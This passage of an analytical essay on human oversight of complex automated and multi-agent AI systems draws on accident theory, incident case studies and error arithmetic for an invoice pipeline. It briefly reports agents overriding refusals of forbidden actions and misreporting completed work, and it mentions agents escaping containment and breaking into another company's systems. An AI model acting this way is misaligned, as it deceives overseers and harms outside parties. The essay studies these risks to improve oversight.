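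Leveson and colleagues also find that Perrow's chart predicts accidents poorly when used to compare whole industries. It places airliners and nuclear weapons among the most dangerous systems, yet both have good safety records, while mining ranks lower and has a bad one. One reason is that the chart leaves out the kinds of harm a system can do. A bakery and a chemical plant may have equally complex processes, but only the chemical plant can release poison. Another reason is that two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. An assessor should therefore rate individual systems, and compare accident rates only between systems that can do similar kinds of harm.

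The engineers also point out that the carriers' most attractive practice, letting anyone stop the work, is safe only if stopping does not create another danger. A sailor may abort a landing but may not order one, and aborting is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic around the ship. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing to avoid one danger can fly too close to an aircraft leaving on a crossing runway. The coding agent's reviewer can always reject its work safely, because the agent has changed only an isolated copy. In the invoice pipeline, any clerk could safely stop a payment, but that would leave the false account number in the supplier records.

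### Organisation as a third variable

If organisation affects how many errors people catch, it can distort any comparison of complexity with autonomy. As Bourrier explains, the Berkeley group reserved the label "high-reliability organisation" for organisations from which society demands operation without failure. These are likely to be the ones running the most dangerous systems. The most complex systems may therefore have the most careful overseers, and a survey could find few accidents among them even if complexity made oversight much harder. In companies that use AI, the bias could go the other way. A firm that connects agents carelessly may also supervise them carelessly, and errors that better staff would have caught would then be attributed to the connections between agents.

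Assessors could measure the effect of organisation by planting errors in a system and having two differently organised teams oversee it. An assessor who cannot run this test should at least say whose oversight a rating describes, because a pipeline that is hard for one clerk with two hours a day to oversee may not be hard for a trained team.

### Reliability and safety

Leveson and colleagues argue that both sides of the dispute confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable loss. The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its parts were reliable. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would. Following its specification, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still above the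 surface.

The invoice pipeline could fail in the same way. Suppose a criminal sends a convincing letter on a supplier's letterhead announcing a new bank account. The extractor copies the number correctly, the updater enters it as designed, and the drafter prepares a payment of the right amount to the account on file. The company then pays the criminal. Testing each agent separately would never reveal the error, because every agent works correctly and the error is that the company allowed a letter to change a supplier's bank details.

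People can also be reliable but unsafe, like the Three Mile Island operators, who made the accident worse by following their training. An organisation that rewards staff only for following procedure may discourage an approver from holding back a payment because something seems odd.

### The dispute over redundancy

The Berkeley group credited much of the carriers' safety to redundancy, meaning backup equipment and several people checking the same thing. Perrow and Sagan think redundancy often makes matters worse. In 1966, a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers had added the zirconium as an extra safety feature, and Dulac and colleagues use the accident to show that safety devices can cause accidents. It is evidence about adding parts to a complex system more than about duplicating them, because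 the zirconium was not a spare for another part.

The main problem with duplicate components is that a single cause can make them all fail. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on one flight because mechanics had fitted new plugs without sealing rings in each. Having three engines protects against a random fault in one of them, but not against the same maintenance mistake in all three.

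Suppose each reviewer of the invoice pipeline misses 10% of the wrong account numbers that are visible as wrong, and reviewers err independently. Suppose also that a share s of wrong numbers is invisible to all of them, because the number on the screen matches the company's corrupted records. The share that k reviewers miss is

m = s + (1 − s) × 0.1ᵏ

| Reviewers | Missed if every error is visible | Missed if 5% are invisible |
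|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

A second reviewer helps in both cases. After that, extra reviewers do almost nothing about errors they cannot see, and each adds as many hours of review as the first. One clerk who telephones suppliers to confirm new numbers would do more, because the supplier's answer doesn't come from the company's records. A second language model checking the first may be a poor substitute if both miss the same errors.

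Adding reviewers may also make each one less careful. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons: a common error can defeat all the guards, each guard may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel protected may take more risks. The second effect must be large to make two independent reviewers worse than one. If one careful reviewer misses 10% of visible errors, two do worse only when each misses more than about 32%, because 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10.

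Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible under certain assumptions, but not how common it is at real sites. Bunn takes a more balanced view in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, concluding that Sagan's argument is a reason to think carefully about the number of guards but doesn't prove that adding more would bring no large benefit.

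Leveson and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the two sides having different kinds of system in mind. Duplication works well against random faults, such as a wrongly set braking engine, in loosely coupled systems, but does little against design errors. Removing the hazard or separating the parts is usually cheaper and more effective against design errors, and can also make the system simpler. Perrow's argument that safety measures always add complexity therefore applies to only some measures.

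### What people know about AI agents

In the high-reliability cases, people understand the technology they work with, which may not be true of AI systems. La Porte and Consolini, whom Dulac and colleagues quote, wrote in 1991 that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". This seems to conflict with the earlier remark that nobody could know every task on a carrier, but both can be true if each part of the ship is understood by someone, even though no one understands the whole.

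The engineers' contrasting case is the Space Shuttle, which had more than 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy it, some of them with backups. At any given time, it flew with over 3,000 waivers for problems that NASA had not fully resolved. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the fuel tank, but still did not fully understand why. The Berkeley group never counted NASA as a high-reliability organisation.

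AI agents resemble the Shuttle more than the carriers in this respect. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* that engineers normally rely on small changes in input causing small changes in output, which generative models do not guarantee. An agent may reject a forbidden action, rephrase it several times, and eventually accept it. An agent can also misreport its work, as in one example where it carries out two steps of a five-step task and reports all five. This is a position paper without new measurements, and newer models may make fewer such errors. But staff need to know when an agent will fail, and they can't learn that from a lower error rate. Someone on a carrier can explain why a braking engine needs a certain setting, but often nobody, including the model's developer, can predict which change of wording will make an agent misread an invoice.

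Staff who don't understand how the models work can still find out which records each agent may change, which agents share a model, and how much time passes between a change and the first payment that relies on it. Air traffic control keeps aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct pilots' mistakes, so its designers did not need to predict every one. An organisation can use the same approach if it understands the links between its agents but not its models, though it has little in common with the high-reliability cases if it understands neither.

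Current safety work may encourage organisations to study too narrow a part of the system. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI developers mostly test and improve models as components, whereas safety depends on the whole system, including the people and their incentives. One of their examples is a US model that selected high-risk patients for extra care, using past healthcare spending as a measure of illness. Black patients spent less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but still missed this. The error came from an assumption that nobody had examined closely enough, and it didn't require much autonomy or a hidden link between agents.

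Kroll and colleagues also dispute that disasters usually come from unforeseeable interactions. In the cases they review, people often knew of the hazards and did not act. If that is typical, mapping how a system's parts interact will help only where someone has the authority and the incentive to act on the findings.

### Normalisation of deviance

Even a careful organisation may become less careful over time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term **normalisation of deviance** for the way people come to accept a breach of safety standards as normal because it has repeatedly done no harm. Before the 1986 Challenger disaster, engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. With each safe return, the damage seemed more acceptable, until managers expected engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe.

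*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies building advanced AI are prone to the same drift. It attributes this to pressure to release products, false reassurance from past success, poor flow of safety information within the company, and weak independent oversight. These companies are also young, and their systems are harder to understand than the Shuttle or an airliner. A company could complete every safety procedure and still drift, because the procedures themselves come to allow more risk.

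Their historical cases are all disasters, chosen because investigators documented them well, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. For AI, they point to safety researchers who resigned in protest and to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into another company's systems. The incident shows that the containment failed, but not that staff had gradually got used to weaker containment. Establishing that would require internal records of what they had accepted before. The argument is more useful as a list of things to check than as a finding about any laboratory.

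The accounts department could drift in the same way. In the first month, the approver rings every supplier whose account number has changed. After 200 calls without finding fraud, the approver rings only about large payments, and later stops ringing altogether. No one has changed the pipeline, its links or its autonomy level, but a false account number is now much more likely to get through. An assessment from the first month would be out of date, so the assessor has to repeat the planted-error test from time to time.

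Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff be able to delay a release without being overruled by the managers who want it, that managers answer objections in writing, and that each new generation of systems have its own evidence of safety. The carriers did something similar to the last of these after a refit, when even an experienced crew spent weeks landing one aircraft at a time before gradually increasing the number. A company that replaces the model in its invoice pipeline could likewise start with a few invoices a day, check each one fully, and add more only while staff keep catching the planted errors.

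## What incident records from automated systems show

Many organisations have had to explain a failure of their systems to a regulator, a city council or their customers. Their accounts, and those of official investigators, describe what overseers did during failures that caused real losses, and some give the timing to a tenth of a second. Such accounts are more common than tests in which an organisation plants errors in its own systems to see who catches them.

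### How to read a record as a test

Anyone looking for complexity in an accident report will probably find it, because the report explains how the parts of the system affected one another. In a fairer method, one person rates the system's autonomy and complexity from its design documents without knowing whether it ever failed, so the ratings serve as predictions. A second person reads about the incident and works out what kept people from noticing, diagnosing or stopping the error.

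If hidden links make oversight hard, people should often see that something is wrong but struggle to work out what, whereas if autonomy makes it hard, they should often notice problems late because they have stopped watching. These are only tendencies, because a hidden link can also conceal an error completely, as in the invoice pipeline.

It also helps to sort failures by kind. Skraaning and Jamieson, who ran the nuclear simulator experiment, proposed three classes in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, summarise:

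- In an **elementary automation failure**, one component fails in isolation. The invoice extractor crashes, for example, and no invoices come through.
- In a **systemic automation failure**, pieces of equipment, logic or functions work badly together. The updater stores a wrong account number, and later steps rely on it.
- In a **breakdown between human and automation**, the person and the machine fail to work together. The approver thinks a low fraud score means that someone has checked the bank details, when the score covers only the supplier and the amount.

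Skraaning and Jamieson put slips by people and organisations in a separate category. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, objects that poor design or training often causes such slips, so they may not belong in a category of their own. How a failure is classified can also depend on where the assessor draws the system's boundary. For example, a failed sensor is an elementary failure to the engineer who replaces it, but part of a systemic failure to a pilot facing six alarms.

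Rating autonomy requires similar care, because a system can act without approval and still have little discretion. A thermostat switches the heating on automatically, but it only follows a rule about temperature. Three of the five systems below have similarly little discretion, while the other two choose among many possible actions.

### Three systems with little discretion

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the program turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

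*Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes how several harmless-looking changes combined to cause a failure. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on-switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When orders with that switch reached the eighth server, they started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

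An internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30. These emails could have warned staff, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but they could not tell where the trades came from because the account collected them from several sources. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not show the account's limit. The technology team then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which let incoming orders start Power Peg on those servers too.

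Knight's staff therefore noticed the problem quickly but could not diagnose it in time. They may not have needed to. Someone who smells gas can turn off the supply before finding the leak, but Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC also concluded that a second technician checking the installation could have found the missed server. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

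MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX, lowered the aircraft's nose to prevent a stall, the loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. It activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle was high, and it took that angle from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, wrong readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Two airliners crashed, about 12 and 6 minutes after take-off, and 346 people died.

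Boeing had expected pilots to treat an MCAS failure as runaway trim, a known fault with its own checklist. But van Paassen and colleagues explain that the sensor that fed MCAS also fed several other functions. Its wrong reading lowered the captain's displayed altitude by over 200 feet and the displayed speed by 13 knots, set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and produced a message about the control forces. By the time MCAS acted, the pilots were dealing with several alarms that did not look like runaway trim.

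The pilots' instruments did not show the angle reading, which would have helped them most. Anyone who saw it indicate a stall from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, would have suspected the sensor. The pilots were in the same position as the invoice approver, who can refuse a payment but cannot see where the account number came from.

The day before the first crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit, and they may have succeeded because he was free to think about the problem. Crews could therefore stop the error, but not reliably.

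The third case involved many more links but no physical danger. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power, and many of its services rely on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find the database through DNS, the internet's address book. An AWS program called the Planner writes plans for keeping the addresses up to date, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them. AWS runs three copies so that the others can keep working if one fails.

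Late on 19 October 2025, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence:

1. The slow Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one in use, which is true at the time.
2. A second Enactor applies a much newer plan and starts deleting old ones.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaces the new plan with its old one.
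4. The second Enactor deletes that old plan, which leaves the database with no address.

Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. None of the Enactors could repair the damage, so people had to.

The engineers found the source in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted 14 and a half hours. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost track of many of them. It then tried to re-register them all at once, but the attempts took so long that they expired and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some machines, which cleared the queue by 5:28 a.m.

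That recovery released a backlog of network updates. New servers went into use before their network settings arrived, so automatic health checks failed on working machines, and another automatic function began taking capacity out of service. Engineers switched that function off at 9:36. The original fault accounted for less than a fifth of the outage, and the rest came from parts reacting to one another's recovery.

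The fault also affected some of the tools and channels people needed to report and fix it, because they depended on the same database as AWS's services. Engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery, and customers could not open support cases for almost three hours.

### Two systems with wide discretion

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car set its own speed and path, and an employee behind the wheel was supposed to take over if necessary.

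The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

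The operator had been looking at a phone. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The lumberjack effect predicts that people will stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and did not adequately check whether they were watching the road. The operator did not need to understand the software to see a person on the road, although a defender of the complexity rating could point out that the operator could not have known that the software lost the movement record when it changed a classification.

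The last case concerns Waymo's driverless taxis, which treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop. In unclear situations, a car may request confirmation from remote staff and wait. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many requested confirmation at once, creating a backlog. Some cars stood still in traffic until the company suspended the service.

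The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarised a hearing on the effects in March 2026. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, The Voice of San Francisco reported, and one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes.

Accounts of the scale differ. The SFCTA and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That number probably comes from Waymo's report to the state of 1,593 stoppages, which The Voice of San Francisco cites. A Waymo spokesperson told the paper that just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once.

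Waymo has not published how many requests the cars made or how many remote staff were working that night. It said it had about 70 on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 (Waymo, 2026). If 70 were also on duty during the power cut, they had 46,200 minutes between them from noon to 11 p.m. Even if the cars had sent one request for each of the 7,000 dark signals, staff would have had 6.6 minutes per request. If each request took two minutes, the review load ratio for the whole period would be about 0.3.

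The backlog makes sense only if the requests came close together, if they took far longer than usual, or if fewer staff were available. If 3,500 requests had come in a single hour, the same 70 people would have had 72 seconds for each, and at two minutes per request the ratio would have been about 1.7. They also had cars in other cities to help. An assessor should therefore calculate the ratio over the time that a request can safely wait. For a car blocking a junction, that is a minute or two, so a low daily average is little evidence that staff can respond in time.

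Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Each car did roughly what Waymo had designed it to do. The trouble came from the power cut, a cautious rule about when to ask for help, and a limited number of people to answer, all of which the cars shared. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, which Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) links to the danger of cars losing contact with their remote staff. In some places, the cars blocked one another. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that clearing such a jam may mean moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

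Waymo's remedy gives the cars more autonomy. The company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, and its director of product management said that cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should shorten the queue for staff, so more autonomy can make the remaining oversight easier. But if the cars handle some kind of dark junction badly, no person will be there to check the decision. Sending one message to every car also creates a new way for a single error to affect the whole fleet.

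### Comparing the cases

| System | Discretion | Links and slack in the design | Main class of failure | What people could not do in time | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's order router | Little | Old and new code shared a switch, and trades went out within moments | Systemic | Diagnose the cause, or decide to disconnect | 45 minutes |
| 737 MAX flight control | Little | One sensor fed many functions, with minutes at most to respond | Systemic, after a sensor fault | Diagnose the cause among other alarms | Flights of 12 and 6 minutes |
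| AWS address system | Little | Many services relied on one database, and errors spread at once | Systemic | Recover from the knock-on failures | 14.5 hours |
| Uber test car | Wide | Few links outside the car, with seconds to respond | Breakdown between human and automation | Notice the danger | 5.6 seconds |
| Waymo fleet | Wide | All cars shared one pool of staff, and a stopped car could wait but traffic could not | Breakdown between human and automation | Answer every request | Several hours |

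A system with little discretion can still be hard to oversee. Knight's router, the 737 MAX and AWS's address system had much less discretion than the Uber and Waymo cars, but the people overseeing those three systems also had great difficulty, in large part because of hidden links.

The table is weaker evidence against an autonomy rating based on approvals. No person approved each order that Knight's router sent, each movement MCAS commanded or each address change at AWS, so all three would score 7 or higher on the ten-level scale. A defender of that scale could argue that the high ratings were correct warnings, with the Waymo cars as a partial exception because the failure occurred at the one step where they waited for a person. But nearly every system in the table would have a high rating, so the table cannot show whether systems with lower ratings are easier to oversee.

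The delays fit the two predictions fairly well. In the three cases with the most hidden links, people saw that something was wrong but had trouble understanding or repairing it. In the Uber case, the machine had taken over the driving, and the person, who had little to do, was not watching. This suggests that complexity and autonomy may cause different problems, so an assessor might need to know which problem to expect as well as which system is worse. But five well-known cases are far too few to establish this, and anyone who rates them now already knows how they ended.

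### Objections to blaming complexity

The 737 MAX also counts against the view that difficulty of oversight depends simply on complexity. One sensor gave a wrong value, one function acted on it, and an engineer can explain the result in a paragraph. The repair made the function safer but more complicated, so an assessor who only counted links would rate the new version as worse. According to van Paassen and colleagues, the new version has five conditions instead of three. It compares both angle sensors, does nothing if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more, and cannot act repeatedly during the same event.

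This is a good objection to using link counts alone, but it is weaker against the idea of interactive complexity, which depends on what operators can understand in the time they have. Investigators had months to work out what had happened, whereas the pilots had minutes. Knowing about MCAS in advance was not enough either, because people also need a workable way to act on what they know. Boeing and the US aviation regulator told airlines how to respond after the first crash, and the crew of the second aircraft did switch off the electric trim. They could not then move the trim by hand at the speed they were flying, and when the electric trim came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

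In *Machine Failing*, a study of accidents involving American military software, Ding (2024) makes the broader objection that researchers pay too much attention to what happens after a system enters service and too little to how the military buys and develops it. Contractors usually worked through fixed stages, from written requirements to a finished product, and operators tried the software only near the end, when it was too late or too expensive to change the basic design.

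In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. They decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. The Aegis display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to calculate this themselves from readings taken at different moments. Ding interviewed an engineer who had asked for an indicator of this rate in the 1970s and had argued with his boss about it.

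On the Vincennes, people decided to fire, so Aegis had much less autonomy at that step than Knight's router or MCAS. Aegis may also have had a hidden link much like the one in the invoice pipeline. In one reconstruction, it automatically gave the airliner a new track number and matched the old number to an American aircraft that was coming in to land on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they got accurate data about the wrong aircraft, which would explain why several of them reported a descent. Ding treats this account as possible but not certain, since the crew may instead have misread a falling distance as a falling altitude.

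Ding replies that the developers should have foreseen the risk of reassigning numbers automatically and at least added an alert. That seems right, but the system could still count as complex. Engineers with time to think might predict an interaction that a crew cannot work out in four minutes, just as one engineer had predicted the sequence at Three Mile Island.

The Patriot air defence system is stronger evidence for Ding's argument. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, three of its 12 engagements involved friendly aircraft. In two of them, Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. In the third, a Patriot radar locked on to an American aircraft, and its pilot destroyed the battery. In one of the three incidents, nearby radars following the same aircraft could produce a false missile track, which is the kind of surprise Perrow's theory predicts.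 But most of the system's trouble in telling friend from foe was known from exercises, and pilots were already afraid to fly near Patriot batteries.

An official task force recommended giving Patriot operators more control over firing, in effect reducing the system's autonomy. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have made much use of that control. In the British case, the crew had about a minute to decide and little information that would have justified overruling the system's identification. If Ding is right, requiring operators to approve firing would have made them responsible for the decision without giving them much control over it.

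Complexity played an even smaller part in an earlier Patriot failure. In 1991, a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers, because a timing error grew the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer that long without restarting it.

Ding grants that the Patriot and Aegis were complex and left little time to respond, but argues that poor development can be the reason a military ends up with such systems. In those cases, procurement is an earlier cause, not an alternative explanation to complexity. If a company buys a badly connected pipeline because nobody consulted the accounts clerks, both the purchasing and the connections are to blame, and an assessor can still predict trouble from the connections. Procurement is a separate explanation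 when it makes oversight harder in other ways, such as through a confusing display or a known fault that nobody corrects, which an assessor who counted only connections would miss.

Ding includes one success, which is unusual in accident research. In August 2021, the US Air Force used planning software from its own development unit to help evacuate more than 120,000 people from Kabul. The software began to fail because the operation needed more flights than it could comfortably handle, but developers in contact with the users fixed it within 12 hours. This shows that people can keep control of a complicated operation under pressure. However, flight planners can delay a departure, whereas a missile crew has only a minute to act, so the case provides little evidence about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

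### Why a low crash rate does not measure oversight difficulty

Waymo can fairly argue that one bad night should not outweigh its safety record. According to company figures that KQED reported after the March hearing, its cars had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. This is strong evidence that the cars drive well, and it counts against any simple claim that more autonomy makes a system more dangerous.

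A crash rate, like any measure of harm, depends on both how often the cars err and how many of those errors people correct. Suppose one fleet makes 100 serious errors in a million miles and its staff correct 95 of them, while another makes two in the same distance and its staff correct neither. The second fleet does less harm, with two uncorrected errors against five, so a passenger should prefer it. A city official planning for an emergency would also want to know that its staff cannot step in when something goes wrong.

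A crash rate also leaves out harm that involves no collision, such as when a car stops at a junction and delays an ambulance for 40 minutes. Most of the more than 100 million driverless miles that Waymo cited after the power cut are little help in predicting rare events that affect every car at once. Waymo said that its confirmation rule had worked in smaller power cuts. The best evidence of how its staff will cope with the next large one is how they coped with previous large ones, and there may have been only one.

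Regulators may need to rate more than autonomy. Senator Markey's office (2026) recommends stricter standards for remote staff where a car has no human driver as backup, which is sensible because nobody in the car can correct a mistake. But two fleets of equally autonomous cars could differ greatly in how hard they are to oversee if one has ten cars for each remote assistant and the other has a hundred, or if all the cars in one fleet are likely to need help at the same moment.

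### What the records leave out

Incident records contain failures and seldom mention how many similar systems ran without trouble. AWS publishes a list of its major outages, for example, but a list of the days on which slow Enactors did no damage would be just as useful for estimating risk. The missing number can reverse a conclusion. Imagine a record of 50 failures, 40 of them in complex systems:

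| Systems in use | Failure rate, complex | Failure rate, simple |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 complex, 2,000 simple | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 complex, 8,000 simple | 2% | 0.125% |

The 50 reports would look the same whether complexity made no difference, as in the first row, or complex systems failed 16 times as often, as in the second.

Companies often have the missing numbers and keep them private. Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how often remote staff step in, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo at first refused to disclose its number of stoppages during the power cut, claiming it was a trade secret. Without such figures, outsiders cannot calculate a review load ratio or a failure rate.

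The people who write an incident record decide what counts as a cause. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times, but Ding found no mention of the company that developed Aegis. AWS and Waymo wrote the main technical accounts of their own failures. They know their systems best, but they have reasons to emphasise the faults they have already fixed.

Hindsight also makes failed systems look more complex than working ones, because investigators trace every link that contributed to a failure, while working systems rarely get that scrutiny. Before August 2012, a rater shown a diagram of Knight's eight servers might have seen eight copies of one program and given the system a low complexity score, because the diagram would not have shown the unused code. Knight's own compliance staff might have done no better, since their reviews never considered whether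 old code on the servers could be dangerous.

A company could avoid much of this bias with its own systems by rating all of them before anything goes wrong and recording every error, including those staff catch. For each error, the company would note when it began and when someone noticed it, understood it and stopped it. The records would then include successful recoveries, like that of the crew that landed the faulty 737 MAX safely, as well as accidents.

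## How errors and review work grow in a pipeline of simple agents

An assessor can estimate how many errors a pipeline will produce, and how many its checks will miss, even without an incident record. Suppose the invoice pipeline handles 2,000 invoices a day. This number and the error rates below are invented for illustration.

### Errors in a chain

If each of the eight steps handles an invoice correctly 99% of the time, the chance that all eight do so is

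0.99⁸ ≈ 0.923

so about 154 of the 2,000 invoices contain an error. With 16 steps, the number would be about 297. To get 99% of invoices right with eight steps, the company would need each step to be right 99.87% of the time, which means cutting its errors to about an eighth.

The calculation assumes that the steps err independently and that no later step corrects an earlier one. On real invoices the errors are probably not independent, because a blurred scan is hard for several steps at once. Suppose 200 of the invoices are hard, and each step gets 90.9% of those right and 99.9% of the others. Each step is still right 99% of the time on average, but only about 121 invoices contain an error, and 107 of those are hard ones. If the pipeline can identify the hard invoices, a reviewer could find most of the errors by checking just those, a tenth of the total.

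Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to single agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length, measured by how long a person would need. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete about 80% of 20-minute tasks.

According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. But the paper also explains that success rates alone cannot settle the matter, because if agents fail early on hard tasks, most tasks still running later are easy, and the risk appears to decline even if it is constant within each task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), however, reports that the risk rises during a run. Its figures are hard to interpret. It gives an average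 reliability of 61% per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, but eight independent steps at 61% would all succeed only about 2% of the time. An assessor should therefore measure errors at the end of the pipeline as well as multiplying the rates for its steps.

Information can also degrade a little at each step. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered factual questions about each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the rate of decline can't be used to predict how current agents would perform. But each rewrite started from the previous one, so even a perfect later step could not have recovered a lost fact.

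Errors accumulate the same way on an assembly line, so a long chain can produce many errors without any interactive complexity. A longer chain also produces more to review. A pipeline that puts 2,000 invoices a day through eight steps produces 16,000 intermediate results a day, and each extra step adds 2,000.

### Checkers that share a model

Suppose the company adds an agent that checks each payment against the original invoice. If the checker misses 10% of errors, about 15 of the 154 wrong invoices get through. If it uses the same language model as the other steps and therefore misses 60%, about 93 get through. The pipeline's autonomy rating is the same in both cases.

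A shared model is a common-mode connection because every agent built on it has its weaknesses, even if the agents have different instructions and see different information. If the model tends to read a handwritten 1 as a 7, the extractor will often misread the digit and the checker will often confirm the mistake.

Running the same checker twice helps little if both runs miss the same errors. Similarly, extra human reviewers help little with errors that none of them can see. An independent checker that misses 10% of errors would reduce the remaining 93 to about nine.

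In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models overlook their own errors. They gave six small models wrong answers to questions about medical images and hid which of the six had produced each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than the others', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after allowing for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. If a checker misses 10% of another model's errors, those ratios imply that it would miss about 20% to 49% of its own, leaving 32 to 75 wrong invoices. The invented 60% is therefore somewhat too pessimistic by this measure. Larger models checking invoices may behave differently.

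Asking a model to start afresh may not help either. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing their first answer, the models made the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases.

Models from different companies can also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. The accounts department would still have a problem in that case, because an invoice could also tempt both models into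 the same mistake.

A different model is therefore a better checker only if it is good at reviewing. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer. A weaker outside model did no better than the original one.

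### Pairs of parts that can interact

Errors can also pass between steps that are not neighbours in the chain. A system with n parts has

n(n − 1)/2

pairs of parts that might affect each other. Eight parts have 28 pairs and 16 parts have 120, so doubling the length of a pipeline more than quadruples the number of pairs.

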